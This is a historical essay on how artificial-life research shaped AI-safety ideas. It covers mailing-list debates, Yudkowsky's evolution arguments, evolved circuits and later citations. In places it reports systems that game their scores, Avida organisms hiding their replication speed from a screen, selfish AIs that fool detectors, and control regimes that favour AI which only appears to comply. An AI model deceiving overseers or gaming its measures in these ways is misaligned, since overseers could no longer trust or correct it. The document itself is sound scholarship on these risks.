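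If safety researchers inherited these arguments from artificial life, there should be citations, people who worked in both fields, or forums where the two groups met. Independent invention is harder to show, because a writer who doesn't cite the earlier work may still have read it. The best evidence for it is a writer who reaches the same idea from a different source. Showing common ancestry requires finding older works that people in both fields read.

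### The Extropians and SL4 mailing lists

Many early writers on AI risk met on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 as a forum for people who hoped technology would extend human life and intelligence. Yudkowsky started a second list, SL4, in 2000. In the essay *The Extropian Creed*, the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel named Moravec, Drexler and Kevin Kelly among the movement's best-known figures. Moravec and Drexler had spoken at the 1987 artificial life workshop, and Kelly had reported on it. But both speakers had already developed their main ideas in robotics and nanotechnology, so their ties to both groups don't show that those ideas came from artificial life.

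In the 1990s, list members mostly discussed evolution as a way to get AI. In *Genius Dogs*, Clark (October 1997) reposted his 1995 secondhand account of an idea of Drexler's. The idea was to fill a simulated world with simple programs that had to solve problems to get food, and then wait. Drexler had reportedly calculated that 10³⁸ machine instructions would simulate every brain that existed before humanity, and that a factory-sized computer built with nanotechnology could run them in two years.

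Finney (1997) replied the same day that brains become intelligent in response to their surroundings, so the simulation would also need bodies, rivals and trees to climb. He guessed that this would take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation, which would stretch Drexler's two years to between 20,000 and 200,000. Clark had doubted that concern about safety would slow such a project, "but perhaps it should", and had thought the biggest danger was probably one that nobody had imagined.

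That December Brian Atkins, who later helped found Yudkowsky's institute, described a television item about simulated creatures, almost certainly Sims's, that were made of blocks and had evolved to swim and walk. Atkins (1997) then imagined software that would let volunteers run organisms on their computers' spare processing time. The organisms would share a virtual world where they could mate and the best offspring would survive. Ray's team had already been running something close to this. Atkins didn't mention any danger. He also didn't mention Ray, and wrote that he hadn't thought much about the idea, so he may well have come up with it himself.

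Finney (1997) was more sceptical and suspected that experimenters sometimes "cooked" such simulations to get the result they wanted. He also doubted that a computer virus would benefit from intelligence, because the extra code would make it too bulky to hide. Spafford had made a similar point about the size of an evolving virus.

News of digital evolution did reach the list. In August 1999, Klaes forwarded a CNN article about Avida in which Ofria said of his organisms, "Any little thing they can take advantage of, they do" (*Exobiology and Virtual Natural Selection*, Klaes 1999). The remark would fit a discussion of specification gaming today, but Klaes added no comment about safety.

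The tone changed in 2000, when list members began to argue about Yudkowsky's plans to build a self-improving AI. J. R. Molloy suggested breeding AIs by genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs, and terminating any that showed unfriendly tendencies. On 6 September Leitl (2000) gave two reasons why this would fail. The first was undecidability, Turing's result, which Langton had also relied on. The second was that people would use a useful AI in large numbers for a long time, until it either expressed a "hidden malignant tendency" or mutated into something dangerous. Ofria's organisms, which hid their speed from a screen much like Molloy's, are a good example of a hidden tendency, though Leitl had no such example.

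Leitl nevertheless thought that evolution was by far the simplest way to produce robust intelligence. Later that month Leitl (2000) noted that Yudkowsky did not want to use evolutionary algorithms, and guessed that this was because the result was very unlikely to be friendly. He added that a machine that kept rewriting itself would have trouble avoiding natural selection. On 2 October Atkins (2000), by then director of the Singularity Institute, told Leitl that the institute should be the least of his worries, since it had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary programming.

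Atkins also forwarded a message that Goertzel had sent to SL4 the day before. Goertzel did not expect AI systems on the internet to be aggressive, because their "fitness" would consist of being useful to people. But he thought one selfish AI in a society of compassionate ones would have an advantage, and owners who noticed would introduce more of them. He thought a global authority could not prevent this on a network that nobody owned, so compassionate AIs would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones. They would need a way to recognise selfishness, which selfish AIs would then learn to fool. Hendrycks made a similar argument in 2023.

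In another message of 2 October 2000, a writer whose name is missing from the archive questioned the fear of an evolved AI. The writer listed the assumptions behind that fear, including that evolution would produce an AI at all, that the AI would not get stuck while improving itself, and that it would want to kill people and succeed. The writer then added another, that replacing humanity with a curious and more conscious intelligence would be bad. Farmer and Belin had already asked their readers to consider this last assumption.

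None of these messages mentions Ray or Tierra, though the archives hold many thousands of others, some of which may. A message to an open-manufacturing group in August 2009 did use Tierra as a warning. Its writer thought that human minds copied into computers would be easy prey for evolved "digital piranha", a trillion of which could fit in the space one such mind occupied, and referred readers to Ray's work.

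The lists therefore show that people who worried about AI knew about artificial life and worried about evolution, but not that knowing about artificial life caused them to worry about evolution.

### Where Yudkowsky got his warnings about evolution

Yudkowsky has used evolution as a warning for most of his career. In his best-known version, he uses the example of people using birth control to argue that training a machine on a simple goal need not give it that goal. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman also discussed this example.

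Yudkowsky's sources for this were mainly biologists. In September 1998 he was arguing with the economist Robin Hanson about whether AI progress comes from a few big insights or many small ones. He cited new work by the biologist H. Allen Orr, who disputed the theory that adaptation consists of many tiny mutations (Yudkowsky 1998). His 2007 essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* used Michael Wade's experiments with flour beetles. When Wade selected whole groups for low numbers, the beetles evolved to eat one another's eggs and young, rather than to restrain their own breeding as some biologists had expected of animals under such selection.

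Yudkowsky's story about beetles is the clearest evidence of independent invention. It shows evolution exploiting a badly chosen measure, and anyone who knew the digital evolution literature could have told a similar story about simulated creatures. But evolution does this as readily in a laboratory jar as in a computer, so a careful reader of biology could learn the lesson without ever hearing of artificial life.

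Yudkowsky also argued that evolution might not matter much among very intelligent machines. On the SL4 mailing list in January 2004, Perry Metzger wrote that getting rid of selection would be like getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky listed further conditions for evolution to matter, including frequent death to free up resources, substantial differences in reproductive success, and many generations. Metzger (2004) replied that single-celled organisms evolve without a fixed lifespan and that even slight advantages add up, which he called the "compound interest effect".

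Both had a point, and a standard equation shows why. If offspring inherit a trait exactly, its average value in a population changes in each generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring and w̄ is the average number. The covariance measures how strongly the trait goes together with having more offspring. A small covariance still produces change, as Metzger said, but slowly. A variant that starts as one in a million and leaves 1 per cent more offspring than its rivals needs about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. One that leaves twice as many needs about 20. If machines redesign themselves thoroughly in less time than that, design will matter more than selection. Yudkowsky used this equation, named after George Price, when he returned to the argument in a 2007 essay that opened with Metzger's remark about gravity.

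Tierra, with its reaper, offered evidence on whether evolution needs frequent death, but Metzger's examples were microbes, domesticated animals, companies and investment strategies.

In his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky rejected evolutionary programming because it produces code that usually does what the programmer asked under the tested conditions but may also do something else. He wanted a machine that could rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought evolution was unsuited to building one. Leitl had guessed this reason fairly well. Sims and Ofria had demonstrated the problem, but Yudkowsky presented it as a general property of the method.

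In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument a more technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Their main analogy for a training process that produces a system with its own goals was evolution producing humans. Safety researchers mostly learned the analogy from this line of work, and in 2026 Sheth and colleagues called it "canonical".

### Evolved circuits and the Avida laboratory

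Specification gaming did pass from artificial life to AI safety research, and its route can be traced through citations. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, a centre of artificial life research, evolved circuits on a chip that software could rewire. One circuit could distinguish a high tone from a low one without the clock that engineers would normally have used. Some of its parts had no connection to the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of their circuits instead worked as a radio and picked up the signal from nearby computers.

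Evolved chips had come up on the Extropians list by May 2000, when Leitl (2000), in a discussion of Yudkowsky's design for an AI, wrote that evolution produces opaque circuits that solve a small problem more compactly than a human designer would. Bostrom retold both Sussex stories in *Superintelligence* in 2014. Two years later, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues cited the radio in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early example of what they called reward hacking. That paper did much to determine which problems machine-learning researchers worked on when they took up safety, so at least one of their standard problems was illustrated with an example from evolved hardware.

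Individual researchers are easier to trace from the 2010s. Jeff Clune worked with Ofria on Avida during his doctorate at Michigan State University. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first presented novelty search at the 2008 artificial life conference. Lehman and Clune helped write the 2018 collection of anecdotes, and the DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna drew on it for her list of specification gaming examples that spring. Lehman and Clune then wrote the 2020 paper on the safety of open-ended search with Adrien Ecoffet, and Sheth and colleagues name it as one of two works they build on. In 2024 Clune co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* with Bengio, Hinton and others for the journal *Science*.

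AI safety research clearly inherited some ideas from artificial life. The same people brought the same examples from one field into the other, and later researchers cited them. But this began in earnest about 25 years after Tierra, and it covered only part of what artificial life researchers had argued about. Lehman and Clune brought over the lessons about badly chosen scores and unpredictable search. No one did as much to bring over Ray's argument for confinement or Spafford's for consent.

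Some 2026 papers cite the older literature directly. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on the drives of AI agents, lists Omohundro's work on AI drives alongside a paper by David Ackley and Michael Littman from the 1990 Santa Fe conference. Ackley and Littman simulated creatures that inherited one neural network for judging whether a situation was good and another for choosing actions. The first stayed fixed for life, while the second learned to choose actions that led to situations the first rated as good. The experiment is among the closest of the 1990s to the alignment problem because evolution shaped the creatures' goals and learning shaped how they pursued them.

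*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) cites both *Concrete Problems* and Mark Bedau's 1997 paper on weak emergence. Bedau used the term for large-scale behaviour that people can work out from a system's rules only by simulating it. Such a citation shows that the authors know the earlier work, though they may have found it after they had their own idea.

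### Common ancestors

In 2018 Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin told the artificial-life conference that the field's debates were much older than most people thought. Their paper, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, begins with Samuel Butler, an English writer who read Darwin's *Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand. In June 1863 Butler published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that humans were "creating our own successors" and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people well as long as they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them.

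Butler kept changing his mind about machines. In 1865 he described them as extensions of the human body. In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he suggested that machines were evolving as parasites on people, who put enormous effort into making them "breed better and better" because it seemed profitable. Farmer and Belin later made the same argument from profit.

Around 1867 the young Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, gave a talk at Cambridge about a machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands. A band tightened whenever its two wheels moved together, so the machine learned by association. Marshall added that it might make others like itself with slight accidental variations, and that those best at finding fuel would last longest, so natural selection would be "in full operation". His paper was not published until 1994, so it could hardly have influenced anyone in artificial life or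 AI safety. But it shows how easily someone who knew Darwin and thought about machinery could reach the idea of machines evolving by natural selection.

Taylor and Dorin found several later arguments in early twentieth-century writing:

| Work | Idea | Later counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Karel Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Humans keep the formula for making robots in a safe | Replicators that do not carry their own plan |
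| J. D. Bernal, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) | People will not let artificial life evolve freely "except for experimental purposes" | Confinement as standard practice |
| S. Fowler Wright, *Automata* (1929) | Machines design their own offspring and replace people | Farmer and Belin's forecast |
| John W. Campbell, *The Machine* (1935) | A machine told to improve itself meets every need, and its makers decline | Gradual disempowerment |
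| Philip K. Dick, *Second Variety* (1953) | Self-manufacturing weapons become too dangerous to approach | Weapons that nobody can dismantle |

Resemblance alone does not make these works ancestors, just as it does not make artificial life an ancestor of AI safety, but some links are documented. Alan Turing said in a 1951 talk that people should expect machines to take control in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*. I. J. Good had worked with Turing during the war, and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. In artificial life, Langton built on Turing's proof and von Neumann's self-copying machine. The historian George Dyson reused one of Butler's titles for a 1997 book about how intelligence might evolve on the internet, and Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) brought the book's argument to a wide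 audience.

NASA's study of self-copying factories, which Farmer and Belin cited, is another shared source. The chapter *More Recent Developments* in Taylor and Dorin's later book quotes the study's warning that a machine able to reproduce in unstructured surroundings would probably need some ability to reprogram itself. Robert Freitas took part in the study and later worked with Merkle on replicators that cannot evolve. Yudkowsky and his colleagues knew the nanotechnology writers well, so this worry could have reached them through nanotechnology rather than artificial life.

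Shared earlier sources probably explain most of the resemblance between artificial-life and AI safety ideas about succession and self-improvement, but less of the resemblance on specification gaming. The writers Taylor and Dorin discuss imagined machines that outgrew or displaced people, while the examples of specification gaming, the tall creatures that fell over and the organisms that hid how fast they replicated, came from experiments.

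### What artificial life did about ethics

In 2000, Bedau, Packard, Rasmussen, Ray and five others published "Open Problems in Artificial Life", a list of 14 challenges for the field. The twelfth was to evaluate how machines would influence the next major transition in evolution, and the last was to establish ethical principles for artificial life.

The most developed work that followed was about chemistry. Bedau and Emily Parke edited *The Ethics of Protocells* (2009), a book on the risks and moral questions of making simple living cells in a laboratory. The subject was urgent because somebody could plausibly release such cells by accident, and researchers could build on the rules biologists already had for similar risks.

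In *Robot Evolution: Ethical Concerns* (2021), Gusz Eiben, Jacintha Ellers, Gerben Meynen and Sven Nyholm discussed the danger that robots able to reproduce and evolve in the physical world might multiply out of control, evolve unwanted behaviour or come to dominate people. Eiben had earlier favoured making all new robots in one central facility, which people could shut down to stop reproduction. Čapek's safe and Merkle's transmitter rely on the same idea, that robots cannot multiply without something their owners control.

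Safety researchers meanwhile wrote their own principles. More Recent Developments also quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute organised in 2017. Principle 22 calls for strict controls on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Artificial life researchers had argued about both abilities for thirty years, but the two fields worked mostly through separate institutions. Artificial life still has its own conference, which met in Waterloo, Canada, in August 2026 and will meet in Prague in 2027.

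### Why so little crossed over

Few of the people involved have written about why so little of artificial life's thinking reached AI safety research, so the reasons largely have to be inferred. One is probably that early safety researchers had rejected evolution as a way to build AI because they thought it too dangerous, which left them little reason to study how the people using it managed the risks.

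The experiments were also small. Leitl (2001) complained that researchers used toy populations and too few generations, fixed the rules of mutation by hand, and then concluded that evolution did not scale. He thought living things had evolved better ways of varying, and that nobody was looking for them. He wrote that evolutionary algorithms had been losing their reputation "for a while now". A safety researcher in 2001 could reasonably have thought that studying Tierra's organisms, which were a few dozen instructions long, would reveal little about a machine more intelligent than people.

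From about 2012 the leading AI laboratories turned to neural networks, which they trained by adjusting one set of weights in small steps to reduce an error. This training had a score, so stories about evolved programs that exploited scores still applied. It normally had no population whose members copied themselves, so parasites, reapers and self-destruct instructions that disappear through mutation seemed irrelevant. Safety researchers' consistent use of the stories about exploited scores supports this explanation, because they would not have kept that one part so consistently if they had simply forgotten artificial life.

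Differences in vocabulary probably also made the earlier work harder to find. Ray wrote about cheaters and Yaeger about indolent cannibals, while machine-learning researchers wrote about rewards. Someone searching for earlier work on reward hacking would not have found Ray's or Yaeger's. Lehman and colleagues helped largely by retelling the old cases in terms the newer field used.

Some ideas went into computer security instead. Stephanie Forrest, who had doubted in 1989 that Ray's machine code would evolve, later worked on computer immune systems, which learn a machine's normal behaviour and flag departures from it. Jeffrey Kephart of IBM presented a similar defence against computer viruses at the fourth artificial life conference in 1994. Successors to these defences protect the computers on which AI companies now train their models, but few alignment researchers would consider them part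 of their field's history.

Philosophers of biology have recently joined the discussion. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, and they find his argument unconvincing as it stands. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) takes evolution more seriously as a threat. It shows how human control can favour AI systems that only appear to comply, even if none of them sets out to deceive anyone. Ofria had watched this happen in Avida some twenty years earlier. The 2026 paper describes the problem with reference to Goodhart's law (an economist's rule from 1975 that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target) and to alignment papers on deception.
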